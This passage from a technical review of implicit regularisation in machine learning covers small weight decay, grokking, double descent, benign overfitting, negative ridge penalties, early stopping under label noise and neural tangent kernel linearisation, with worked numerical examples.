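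- The loss is smooth (three continuous derivatives and slightly more) and belongs to a class of "tame" functions that includes polynomials, exponentials and logarithms.
- Without weight decay, training from the same start stays bounded. It then converges to some point w∞.
- The stationary points connected to w∞ form a smooth surface M, and the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction that leaves M. All points of M are then local minimisers.

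Boundedness rules out separable classification. It also excludes the matrix completion problem of Razin and Cohen, in which the unpenalised weights grow forever.

As λ goes to zero, training splits into two phases. Over any fixed stretch of time the path converges to the path without weight decay, so it approaches w∞. This phase lasts for a time of order ln(1/λ). Then, at times of order 1/λ, the weights slide along M. In the rescaled time τ = λt, the slide follows

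dw/dτ = −P(w)w, starting from w∞,

where P(w) is the orthogonal projection onto the directions tangent to M at w. Weight decay pulls straight towards the origin, the loss cancels the part of the pull that would leave M, and the remainder is the direction along M in which the norm falls fastest. In the linear model P(w) is the fixed projection onto the null space, and the equation gives back exp(−λt)z₀.

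The proof tracks Φ(w), the point that training without weight decay would reach from w. A step down the loss gradient does not change Φ(w), because it only moves the weights along a path that already leads there. So only weight decay moves Φ(w), at a speed proportional to λ. Once w is close to M, it nearly coincides with Φ(w), so it moves along M with Φ(w).

The diagonal network from earlier, with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and every uᵢ and vᵢ starting at α, allows an exact calculation. Weight decay adds −λuᵢ and −λvᵢ to the two training equations, whose solutions become

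uᵢ = α exp(2Hᵢ − λt) and vᵢ = α exp(−2Hᵢ − λt).

Once the model fits the data, a run with small weight decay λ passes through the solutions that unpenalised training would reach from the shrinking starting scale α·exp(−λt). For the example with input (2, 1), label 5 and a start at α = 1, the coefficients go from (2.04, 0.92) to (2.42, 0.155) at λt = 2.3 and (2.49, 0.016) at λt = 4.6. They tend to the ridge limit, (2.5, 0). With the input (2, 1.9), convergence is much slower, and the second coefficient falls to 0.02 only at λt ≈ 46.

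### Why the slide can stop too early

The ridge limit is the shortest exact fit only if one finds the global minimum of the ridge objective, and the slide may miss it because it only goes downhill from w∞. Boursier and colleagues prove that, as λ goes to zero, the final weights can accumulate only at points of M where w is perpendicular to M, so that no small move along M shortens the weights to first order. Such a point may be only a local minimum of the norm on M, or even a saddle point. If the slide converges to a strict local minimum, the final weights converge to that point.

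A small residual network can get stuck this way. Its layer adds ux to the input x, and an output weight v multiplies the sum, so the prediction is (1 + u)vx. For the example x = 1 with label 2, the exact fits form two separate curves, one with v positive and one with v negative. Training that starts at (u, v) = (−3, −1), which already fits the example, moves along the negative curve and stops near (−2.22, −1.64), a vector of length 2.76. The shortest exact fit is near (0.75, 1.14) on the other curve, with length 1.37.

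To change curves, the weights would have to pass through a point where the model predicts zero and the training loss is 2. The penalised loss starts at 5λ and never rises under gradient flow, so the weights cannot cross if λ is below 0.4. A smaller penalty only makes them slide more slowly along their current curve.

### Experiments with matrices and networks

Boursier and colleagues tested the two phases on matrix completion. They drew a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three and revealed half of its entries at random. They then fitted UVᵀ, where U and V each had ten columns, using standard normal starting weights and λ = 0.001. The training loss dropped almost to zero by about t = 1, when all the singular values of UVᵀ were large and the error on the full matrix was high. From around t = 100, all but three singular values began to shrink, and by about t = 10,000 UVᵀ matched the true matrix. This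 fits the theory, because among exact fits, ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) is smallest where the nuclear norm of UVᵀ is smallest.

However, the theorem does not cover the end of that run, because its proof excludes singular points, where the exact fits need not form a smooth surface. Musat shows that, for a smooth network with enough weights, almost every choice of labels gives a set of exact fits with no singular points. Labels taken from the entries of a low-rank matrix are among the exceptions. At the shortest factorisation of a rank-three matrix, small changes of U and V can move UVᵀ in only 111 independent directions, too few to adjust 200 observed entries independently. Boursier and colleagues list such points as an open problem.

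They also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points from a function made of three ReLUs, again with λ = 0.001. ReLU is not smooth, so the theorem does not apply, but the same two phases appeared. By t = 1 the network fitted the points but predicted poorly between them. By about t = 100,000 its weight vector had a much smaller norm, and the network predicted well.

Musat's main test used modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers below p and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Musat trained small two-layer ReLU networks on this task with squared error and weight decay, and at every step compared the direction of the update with an estimate of the direction that reduces the norm while still fitting the training data exactly. The two directions agreed most closely while the test loss was falling.

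A further experiment removed the fitting phase altogether. For a first layer W₁ that produces hidden activations H, the shortest second layer that fits the labels Y is H⁺Y. Musat fixed the second layer at this solution and let only the first layer move, in the direction that lowers

‖W₁‖² + ‖H⁺Y‖².

Training thus moves the first layer toward features for which the minimum-norm solution has a small norm. With p = 37, 512 hidden units and 70% of the number pairs used for training, the training loss was zero throughout. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, which corresponds to λt ≈ 2. The first layer ended up placing the numbers on circles, as also happens in ordinary training on modular addition. The simulation shows that norm reduction is sufficient to produce the delay and the circles, but because it approximates the second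 layer's dynamics, it does not show that ordinary training follows the same path.

### What this explains about grokking

Power and colleagues introduced the term grokking in 2022 for an improvement in test error that comes long after a model has fitted its training data. They observed it in a small transformer trained with weight decay on modular addition. In the linear model, this delay needs no special mechanism, because gradient descent fits the row-space part of the weights quickly and weight decay removes the rest slowly.

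In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove this behavior for ridge regression with noiseless labels that some weight vector fits exactly. The training error becomes small early, while the test error stays large for a time proportional to 1/λ and eventually falls below any chosen level. The proof requires random initial weights, enough examples, many more weights than examples and a small enough λ. They point out that Boursier and colleagues establish the two phases but don't prove that the early solution predicts badly or that the late one predicts well.

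The experiments used 100 examples, 1,000 weights, inputs with variance 1/1,000 per entry, initial weights with variance 1, λ = 0.0001 and a step size of 1. For these values, the bounds imply that the training error is below 0.01 after about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. The measured delay between the fall in training error and the fall in test error grew in proportion to 1/λ and with the logarithm of the initial variance, consistent with the bounds. The delay depended on the settings in a similar way in a ReLU network with both layers trained.

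The threshold of 0.01 is fairly easy to meet, however. The true weights have length 1, so a model that predicts zero for every input has a test error of only 0.001. The late improvement in these runs comes almost entirely from removing the influence of the initial weights, and hardly at all from learning the target, which 100 examples barely determine.

On this account, grokking can be avoided. Starting with smaller weights, using a larger λ or training for longer shortens or ends the delay, and a linear model that starts at zero has no leftover part for weight decay to remove. It is less clear how much of the grokking in real networks this explains, and researchers disagree about the role of weight decay. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking in regression requires it. But Xu and colleagues cite work in which Levi and others found grokking in linear regression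 without weight decay, when the numbers of weights and examples were nearly equal.

Small eigenvalues can produce such a delay. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the training loss is almost zero at t = 1,000. If new inputs have variance 1 in all three directions, the test error is still 0.82 then and falls to 0.14 only at t = 10,000. Whether this counts as grokking depends on how close to zero the training loss has to be.

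In classification, grokking without weight decay is less controversial, because the direction of the weights keeps turning towards the maximum-margin separator long after every training label is correct. According to Boursier and colleagues, earlier experiments found that the improvement comes much later and less sharply without weight decay. Other researchers have traced grokking, or its absence, to instabilities of adaptive optimisers and to rounding errors in the softmax function, which converts a network's outputs into probabilities. Several papers attribute grokking to a shift from nearly fixed features to changing ones. This explanation can be compatible with the slide, because weight decay can cause the shift. Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that the conditions for grokking often arise in practice.

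None of the theorems about the slide concerns test error, and a shorter weight vector does not always predict better. In the example with input (1, 1) and label 2, the final weights (1, 1) are right because the correct rule was addition. If the correct rule had been to double the second number, the same run with λ = 0.01 would have had a test error of 0.002 at t = 2, and weight decay would then have raised it to about 2. With noisy labels, an arbitrarily small λ may prevent good predictions altogether, so Xu and colleagues could not extend their proof to that case, although they found grokking there in simulations.

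## Judging whether the minimum-norm solution predicts well

Gradient descent from zero and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty both converge to X⁺y whatever the labels are. They would do so even if every label were decided by a coin flip, and X⁺y would then predict new labels no better than chance. Judging whether X⁺y predicts well therefore requires assumptions about the data, above all about how the true weights relate to the directions in which the inputs vary.

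### Inputs that vary equally in all directions

Suppose each label is xⱼᵀθ plus noise of variance σ², where θ is the vector of true weights and r² is its squared length. Suppose also that the inputs are isotropic, meaning that their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow with the ratio γ = p/n fixed. For γ > 1, the excess risk of X⁺y approaches

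r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1).

The lemma by Muscarnera and colleagues gives the same expression when training starts at zero, although its γ is the inverse of this one.

The r² term is the signal lost because the training inputs span only n of the p dimensions. On average, X⁺y recovers a fraction n/p of the squared length of θ. The σ² term comes from fitting label noise, which gives the weights a variance of σ²/(nsᵢ) along each eigenvector with sᵢ > 0. These variances add up to about σ²/(γ − 1). For γ < 1, no signal is lost, and the excess risk is σ²γ/(1 − γ).

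With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 5. The formulas of Hastie and colleagues give these values for the fitted models:

| γ = p/n | Missing signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk of X⁺y | Squared length of X⁺y | Excess risk of ridge at its best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.5 | 1.98 |
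| 1.81 | 2.24 | 1.23 | 3.47 | 4.0 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 | 0.61 | 4.59 |

The excess risk peaks where p is close to n because X⁺y divides by the positive eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, and some of them are tiny there. The smallest positive eigenvalue is about (√γ − 1)², which is 0.0024 at γ = 1.1, 0.12 at γ = 1.81 and 4.7 at γ = 10.

Counting exact fits leads to the same conclusion. When p = n there is exactly one, and it has to fit the noise even if that takes large weights. Each additional weight allows more exact fits, so the minimum-norm fit can spread the same labels over more columns and keep the weights smaller overall.

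This second fall in test error is part of a pattern that Belkin and colleagues named double descent, after observing it in methods such as neural networks and random forests. Test error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak near p = n and then falls again. The table lacks the first fall because the model includes every input that matters, however small γ is.

In this example, the lowest excess risk for γ > 1 is 3.47, at γ = 1.81, which is higher than the excess risk of 1 at γ = 0.5. The second descent therefore doesn't show that larger models are better. Beyond γ = 1.81, the excess risk rises again towards 5, because the error from lost signal grows faster than the error from noise shrinks. If r² is no larger than σ², X⁺y is worse than predicting zero at every γ > 1.

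Extra weights look more useful when they bring in new information. Hastie and colleagues model this by giving the learner only some of the relevant inputs. The inputs it sees capture a share 1 − (1 + γ)^(−a) of the signal, and the missing ones act as extra label noise. With a = 1 and the same r² and σ², least squares with γ < 1 never beats predicting zero, and X⁺y reaches its lowest excess risk, about 4.62, near γ = 5.4. Ridge regression with the best penalty reaches 4.16 near γ = 1.4, with about a quarter as many weights.

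Ridge regression also removes the peak, as the last column of the table shows. Double descent therefore depends on having too little regularisation as well as on model size. Hardt and Recht (2021) add in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that, rather than following this curve, test error in practice often falls steadily as models grow, and sometimes has several bumps.

### How weak directions absorb noise

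With isotropic inputs, the directions that dilute the noise also dilute the signal. A great many low-variance directions can dilute the noise without diluting the signal if the signal lies only in a few high-variance directions.

Take 100 training examples. One input direction has variance 1 and carries the whole signal, with θ of length 1 along it. Another 10,000 directions have variance 0.001 each, and the label noise has variance 1. Split the matrix of inner products, K = XXᵀ, into a part S from the strong direction and a part W from the weak ones. Each diagonal entry of W adds up 10,000 squares that average 0.001, so it is close to 10. Each off-diagonal entry adds up products of random sign, which mostly cancel and leave about 0.1. So W is close to 10 times the identity matrix, and

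K ≈ S + 10·I.

Ridge regression on the strong direction alone uses S + nλI. The minimum-norm solution therefore treats the strong direction as ridge regression with λ = 10/100 = 0.1 would, even though it has no explicit penalty and fits every label exactly. In general, the built-in penalty is the sum of the weak directions' variances divided by n.

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, prove that adding random columns to any data matrix can make the minimum-norm solution approach ridge regression. If the q added columns contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance nλ/q, the minimum-norm weights on the original columns converge to the ridge solution with penalty λ as q grows. The random columns don't affect predictions in the limit, even if new inputs contain them too.

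The model fits the label noise through the weak parts of the training inputs, which are nearly orthogonal to one another, as in the earlier comparison of gradient descent with one pass of stochastic gradient descent. Each weak part has a squared length of about 10, but its inner product with the weak part of a new input is only about 0.1, so a noise term u in one label changes the new prediction by about 0.01u. Together, the 100 noise terms add a variance of about 0.01 to the prediction.

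The total excess risk in the example is about 0.027, compared with 1 for predicting zero and about 0.010 for least squares on the strong direction alone, which requires knowing which direction is strong.

### Which spectra make overfitting benign

Peter Bartlett and colleagues turned this mechanism into a condition on the inputs in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). Overfitting is benign if the excess risk goes to zero as n grows even though the model fits noisy labels exactly. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the input covariance, which are the variances of new inputs along its eigenvectors. Let k be the smallest number of leading directions for which

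Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ μᵢ ≥ c·n·μₖ₊₁,

where c is a constant. After removing the k strongest directions, the built-in penalty from the rest is then at least c times as large as any remaining variance. Up to constants, label noise adds

σ² (k/n + n/R), with R = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ μᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ μᵢ²,

to the excess risk. R equals the number of weak directions if their variances are equal, and it is smaller if they are unequal. So k must be small compared with n, and R must be large compared with n. Preserving the signal adds a further requirement: the sum of all the variances must be small compared with nμ₁, or else the built-in penalty shrinks even the strongest direction.

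The condition holds when one direction has variance 1 and n² directions have variance n^(−3/2). The example above is the case n = 100. For large n, k is 1, the built-in penalty is 1/√n and R is n². The noise term is about 2σ²/n. If the signal lies in the strong direction, shrinking it adds about r²/n to the error, and both terms go to zero as n grows.

The variances 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, 1/i², … fail. The sum of the variances after the first k is about 1/k, so the condition becomes 1/k ≥ cn/k², or k ≥ cn. The number of strong directions therefore grows in proportion to n, and the noise term never goes to zero. Any power law i^(−a) with a > 1 fails the same way. Isotropic inputs fail for the opposite reason, because their built-in penalty is at least as large as the variance of the signal directions.

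Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, replace the unspecified constants with an exact built-in penalty τ, which solves

Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + τ) = n.

For n and p of similar size, they prove that the minimum-norm solution is distributed almost like a ridge estimator with penalty τ in a simpler problem with a different noise level. Written in terms of τ, the general formula of Hastie and colleagues for the excess risk is

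n/(n − D) · Σᵢ μᵢθᵢ² τ²/(μᵢ + τ)² + σ² D/(n − D), with D = Σᵢ (μᵢ/(μᵢ + τ))²,

where θᵢ is the component of θ along the i-th eigenvector of the covariance.

For isotropic inputs, τ is γ − 1 and D is n/γ, which recovers the earlier formula. As p approaches n, τ falls to zero and D approaches n, so both denominators vanish and produce the peak. For the variances 1/i², with many more weights than examples, D is about n/2. The noise term is then about σ², so even with unlimited data the model has about twice the unavoidable error on new labels. The proofs do not cover the spectrum used in this last calculation.

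### When the best penalty is zero or negative

In the isotropic table, ridge regression at its best penalty, λ* = σ²γ/r², always beats X⁺y, as expected when the signal has no preferred direction. Han and Xu show that for most θ this penalty simultaneously comes close to minimising the error on new inputs, the error on the training inputs and the distance of the weights from θ. "Most" refers to directions drawn at random, and a random direction in thousands of dimensions almost never lines up with the strongest directions of the data.

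Real signals may well line up with them. Kobak and colleagues used data from 64 rats, with the activity of 3,116 genes in each rat's liver as inputs and ten clinical measurements as labels. They fitted a separate ridge regression for each measurement and estimated its test error by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error had a clear minimum at a penalty above zero, and much smaller penalties overfitted. With all 3,116 genes, the error was lowest at the smallest penalty tried for five of the ten measurements, and close to its lowest at a vanishing penalty for four others. Kobak and colleagues saw the same effect in several other genomics datasets.

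They then reproduced the pattern in a simulation with 64 examples, in which the predictors were weakly correlated with one another and had equal effects on the label, so the signal lay entirely along the direction in which the predictors vary most. The best penalty was negative once there were more than about 600 predictors. With 1,000 predictors it was about −2.3 (the paper reports −150 because it does not divide by n), compared with a built-in penalty of about 999/64 = 15.6.

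A negative penalty rewards larger weights, which makes sense when the data already shrink the weights too much. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows this for models that contain pure-noise predictors. The best explicit penalty is approximately the ideal total penalty minus the built-in one, so it is zero if the built-in penalty is already ideal and negative if it is too large.

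The example with one strong direction shows why the best penalty often stops short of removing the whole excess. With 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001, the best penalty is about 0.01 and hardly improves on a vanishing one. With a million weak directions of variance 0.00001 instead, the built-in penalty is still 0.1, but less noise reaches new predictions. The best penalty is then about −0.065, which lowers the excess risk from about 0.017 to 0.011. The ideal total penalty for the strong direction alone would be 0.01, which would suggest a penalty of −0.09, but going that far would magnify the noise stored in the weak directions.

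A negative λ must also stay above minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n, where the matrix that ridge regression inverts becomes singular and the weights grow without bound. Kobak and colleagues ran into this problem when predicting the value of MNIST digits from 2,000 random features of 64 images. When they averaged over the 80 of 100 random training sets whose smallest eigenvalue was large enough to avoid it, the best penalty was about −1.25 in the units used here. For the other 20, the error had sharp peaks at negative penalties.

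Later theorems describe when the sign changes. Wu and Xu show in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) that a larger penalty always reduces the variance from label noise, so the sign depends on what it does to the signal:

- If the signal is larger in high-variance directions, shrinkage only adds bias when weights outnumber examples. Without label noise, the best penalty is then negative.
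- If the signal is larger in low-variance directions, a positive penalty helps even without label noise.

According to Tsigler and Bartlett's *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020), a negative penalty can help when the variances drop sharply and then level off, as in the example above, and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) relaxes Wu and Xu's strict alignment assumption and gives a condition that compares alignment with the noise level.

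A vanishing penalty can be the best choice over a range of noise levels. Hastie and colleagues find this in a model where about 20 hidden variables determine the label and every input is a noisy measurement of them. The independent measurement errors act like the weak directions, and adding inputs averages the errors out. With many more inputs than examples, the excess risk keeps falling as p grows, and the best λ tends to zero even though the labels are noisy.

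The theory gives no general reason to prefer λ = 0 for a particular dataset. A positive penalty looks necessary under the isotropic formula but useless on the gene data. The difference depends mostly on whether the signal follows the strong directions.

### Stopping early when some labels are random

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) asked in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* whether the best time to stop training must come before the model has fitted the noisy labels.

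Their training set contained 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each with a fixed, randomly chosen label of cat or dog. During training they measured the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and the share of automobiles that the model had not yet memorised. The models had between about 1 and 100 trainable weights per training image. They trained the networks with squared error for 1,500 passes through the data, without weight decay or data augmentation.

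In smaller and shallower networks, and in a model with fixed random convolutional features, test error reached a minimum and then rose as the model memorised the automobiles, as the usual advice assumes. The larger and deeper convolutional and residual networks had their lowest observed test error after they had memorised every automobile, and it hardly rose afterwards. This also happened with cross-entropy loss and data augmentation, and when cats and dogs had the random labels instead of automobiles.

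To show that such behaviour is possible in theory, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyse gradient flow with a fixed kernel. Inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and n/d stays fixed as both grow. A share ε of the labels is random, and the rest are the sign of one linear function of the input. Up to an overall scale and a constant that doesn't affect the result, the kernel matrix becomes

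XXᵀ/d + b·I.

The linear part of the kernel, XXᵀ/d, can learn the shared rule. The multiple of the identity, bI, comes from the nonlinear part, which lets the model memorise individual examples. This multiple plays the role of the matrix W from the weak directions. At convergence, predictions on new inputs use the filter s/(s + b) along a direction where XXᵀ/d has eigenvalue s, as ridge regression with penalty b would.

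Everything then depends on how b compares with the critical value

b_c = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

which is about 1.45 when 20% of the labels are random.

- When b is below b_c, the linear part dominates. Test error falls and then rises, so the best stopping time is finite.
- When b is above b_c, test error falls until the model fits every label. The endpoint is the best point on the path, but a kernel with b = b_c would do better.
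- When b equals b_c, the endpoint has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

This happens because training fits the weak directions last. In a fully fitted direction, the ratio of prediction variance to useful signal is proportional to (s + b_c)/(s + b). If b is below b_c, this ratio is highest in the weakest directions, so late training adds more variance per unit of useful signal than earlier training did. If b is above b_c, the ratio is lowest in those directions, and late training still helps.

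The critical value doesn't depend on the number of examples per dimension or on the size of the starting weights. For a kernel with b = 1.89, stopping early helps only if more than about 26% of the labels are random. Above that level, it lowers test error by only a few tenths of a percentage point in the cases that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot.

If b is too small, an explicit ridge penalty can raise the total to b_c and reach the lowest possible error, though the model then no longer fits every label exactly. Early stopping comes close to that error but never reaches it, as expected when the signal has no preferred direction. If b is too large, the best non-negative penalty is zero. The same filter formula implies that a negative penalty could lower the total to b_c, a case that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave out.

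The theory does not explain the experiment. It assumes a fixed kernel, while the networks' features change during training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not show that large networks learn features with a balance close to b_c, or explain how depth, size or the optimiser would produce that balance. Earlier analyses of shallow networks that do learn features found that fitting noisy labels eventually harms predictions. The theory also assumes that the direction of the true rule is unrelated to the directions in which the inputs vary most, so it does not cover signals like those in the gene data.

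An older experiment gives a reason to doubt that the finding extends to all large networks. Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network without explicit regularisation on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Its test accuracy reached 63.2% during training but fell to 59.8% by the end. On CIFAR-10 they saw no benefit from stopping early. The ImageNet result does not contradict Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, who limit their hypothesis to networks with competitive test performance. The unregularised network was not competitive, since the same network reached 77.8% with all its regularisers on.

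### Minimum-norm kernel fits in 2016

Zhang and colleagues had also tested the minimum-norm solution directly, by solving the n × n kernel system Ka = y for the whole training set. For MNIST, the matrix was 30 gigabytes, and solving the system took less than three minutes on a 24-core workstation.

| Dataset | Features or kernel | Test error with an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Kernel on the raw pixels | 1.2% |
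| MNIST | Gabor wavelets, which respond to edges at different scales and angles | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network with 32,000 random filters | 17% |

A ridge penalty did not improve either MNIST result, but it lowered the error of the random-filter model on CIFAR-10 from 17% to 15%. The minimum-norm models fit every training label exactly, and their results made it harder to argue that an exact fit must predict badly. The features also matter a great deal, because all four rows use the minimum-norm solution, yet on CIFAR-10 the error was 46% with one set of features and 17% with another.

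Zhang and colleagues warned against using the norm to predict test error. On MNIST, the norm of the minimum-norm solution rose from about 220 to about 390 with wavelet features, while the test error halved. Norms in different feature spaces are not comparable. For example, multiplying every feature by ten divides the solution's norm by ten without changing its predictions.

A smaller norm can accompany worse predictions even when the inputs keep the same scale. In the isotropic table, the squared length of X⁺y falls from 4.0 to 0.61 between γ = 1.81 and γ = 10, while its excess risk rises from 3.47 to 4.61. Minimizing the norm selects one exact fit within a model, but the length of that fit does not rank different models.

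### Estimating test error from the training data

The training error of an exact fit is always zero, so it is no guide either. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this problem by removing each example in turn, fitting the rest and predicting the missing label. Hastie and colleagues give a shortcut for the minimum-norm solution that needs only one matrix inverse. If K = XXᵀ is invertible, the error on example j when training leaves it out is

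(K⁻¹y)ⱼ / (K⁻¹)ⱼⱼ.

For two examples with inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and both labels equal to 2, K has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The entries of K⁻¹y and the diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are all 2/3, so their ratio, the left-out error, is 1 for each example. Fitting only the second example confirms this for the first, since it gives the weights (0, 1, 1), which predict 1 instead of 2.

The average squared left-out error estimates the test error, including the noise in new labels. The same formula works for any kernel. Replacing K with K + nλI gives the left-out errors for ridge regression, so before deciding whether to train to convergence, one can compare a vanishing penalty with positive penalties and with negative ones above the limit. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic inputs and a signal without a preferred direction, choosing a positive λ this way is asymptotically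 as good as knowing the best one.

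## Applying the argument to neural networks

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so the least-squares proofs apply directly only to a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights. If the weights hardly move during training, the approximation stays accurate, and training ends near the exact fit that changes the weights least.

### The linearised network

Let f(x; w) be the network's output for input x, and let f₀(x) be its output at the starting weights w₀. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at w₀. It is a list of p numbers, one for each weight. Close to w₀,

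f(x; w) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)ᵀ(w − w₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the weight change u = w − w₀, even though it can be a complicated function of x. Training it with squared error is therefore ordinary least squares with inputs g(xⱼ) and labels yⱼ − f₀(xⱼ). Training starts from u = 0 whatever w₀ is, so gradient flow ends at the shortest u that fits these labels.

The kernel form of the minimum-norm solution then gives the trained predictor. Define K(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′), and let K be the n × n matrix of these values for the training inputs. If K is invertible, the prediction at convergence is

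f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named K(x, x′) the neural tangent kernel in 2018. It is large when the same small change in the weights moves the outputs for both inputs.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the change in weights, (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², to the training loss, which replaces K⁻¹ with (K + nλI)⁻¹ in the predictor. As λ falls to zero, this predictor approaches that of the linearised network trained to convergence. In that limit the change in weights has length √(rᵀK⁻¹r), where r = y − f₀(X) is the vector of the untrained network's errors.

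### Why the kernel can stay nearly fixed

The formula describes the real network only if g(x) stays close to its starting value throughout training. One way to ensure this is to multiply the network's output by a large constant A. For example, the one-weight model A(w² − 1)/2 starts at w = 1 with output zero and has to reach the label 1, which it does when w² = 1 + 2/A. Its kernel is A²w², so training multiplies the kernel by 1 + 2/A. That factor is 3 for A = 1, 1.2 for A = 10 and 1.02 for A = 100. With a larger A, the weight moves less to fit the label, so the gradient changes by a smaller proportion.

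Great width has the same effect. Consider a network with h hidden units whose output is

(1/√h) Σₖ aₖ σ(bₖᵀx),

where σ is the activation function and all the weights start as independent random numbers of ordinary size. Each unit contributes a term of order 1/h to the kernel, so the kernel is an average over h random units. By the law of large numbers it is almost the same for every random start. Fitting the labels requires a total weight change of order 1, which the h units share, so each unit moves by about 1/√h. The average over units then changes by no more than about 1/√h, or 1% for 10,000 hidden units.

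*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the infinite-width limit under the standard scaling, in which the weights barely move and training is kernel regression with a fixed kernel. Other scalings of the weights and step size let an infinitely wide network change its features, so width alone does not guarantee a fixed kernel.

### What the untrained network leaves behind

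The trained predictor contains a part that has nothing to do with the labels:

f₀(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X).

The starting weights add a term to the trained network's prediction, equal to the untrained network's output minus the kernel's reconstruction of that output from its values at the training inputs. In a linear model this term is xᵀz₀, where z₀ is the null-space part of the starting weights. For a wide network it averages to zero over random initializations, so it adds variance to the test error.

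For example, suppose there is one training input x₁, and the untrained outputs at x₁ and at a new input x each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. If K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁) is also 0.5, the leftover part has variance 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. This variance adds to the expected squared error at x, even though the network fits the training example exactly.

A start with zero output removes the leftover part completely. One can build it from two copies of the same network with the same random weights, using

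(f(x; w) − f(x; w′))/√2

as the output. The copies cancel at the start, and the kernel equals that of a single copy. Subtracting the fixed function f₀(x) from the network's output during training and afterwards achieves the same thing without a second copy. Setting only the last layer to zero also gives a zero output, but it changes the kernel, because the earlier layers then have zero gradient at the start.

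### Distance from the start and ordinary weight decay

Ordinary weight decay penalises ‖w‖², the distance from zero, and in a network this differs greatly from penalising ‖w − w₀‖². For a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. Differentiating with respect to c gives g(x)ᵀw₀ = L·f₀(x), so the linearised network equals g(x)ᵀw − (L − 1)f₀(x). With a vanishing penalty on ‖w‖², its predictor is

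K(x, X) K⁻¹ y − (L − 1) · [f₀(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X)].

The bracket is the earlier leftover term multiplied by −(L − 1), so with four layers its variance is nine times as large as under a penalty on the distance from initialisation. If the network outputs zero at initialisation, the bracket vanishes and the two penalties give the same linearised predictor.

The agreement does not carry over to the real network. If the network has a million weights that start with variance 1, then w₀ has length about 1,000, while fitting the labels takes a change of order 1. Weight decay pulls the weights towards solutions near the origin, which is about a thousand times farther from w₀ than the nearest fit, and the linear approximation is useless there. A run with small weight decay can therefore first fit the data with a function close to the kernel predictor and later move away from it, as in the two phases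 of the theorem on small weight decay.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) connects this departure to late improvements in test error. In its analysis, the training errors that remain after the network has memorised its data keep changing the kernel. They strengthen it along a direction that suits the task, while weight decay counteracts that growth.

A penalty on distance from w₀ instead holds the network near its linearisation. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) bound the movement of the weights by a constant times (1 − exp(−λt))/λ. This bound never exceeds the constant divided by λ, whereas without a penalty it grows in proportion to t.

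### Lazy and rich training

Researchers call training lazy when the kernel stays nearly fixed, so that the network behaves like a linear model around its starting weights. They call it rich, or feature learning, when the kernel and the internal features adapt to the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the two regimes among the field's simplifying limits, alongside infinite width and depth. Most real networks lie between the two regimes. According to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), where a network lies depends on the overall scale of its starting weights and their relative scale across layers, and smaller scales usually favour rich training.

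The row-space argument fails in the rich regime because the gradients change as the weights move. This is why the diagonal networks from earlier come close to the kernel's solution only when their initial weights are large.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that ordinary training falls outside the lazy regime. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* concludes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) cites several studies that found considerable deviations between finite networks and the infinite-width kernel, and derives corrections to the kernel in powers of 1/width. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) compared trained networks with kernel regression as they added layers, and found that the two errors did not change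 in matching ways.

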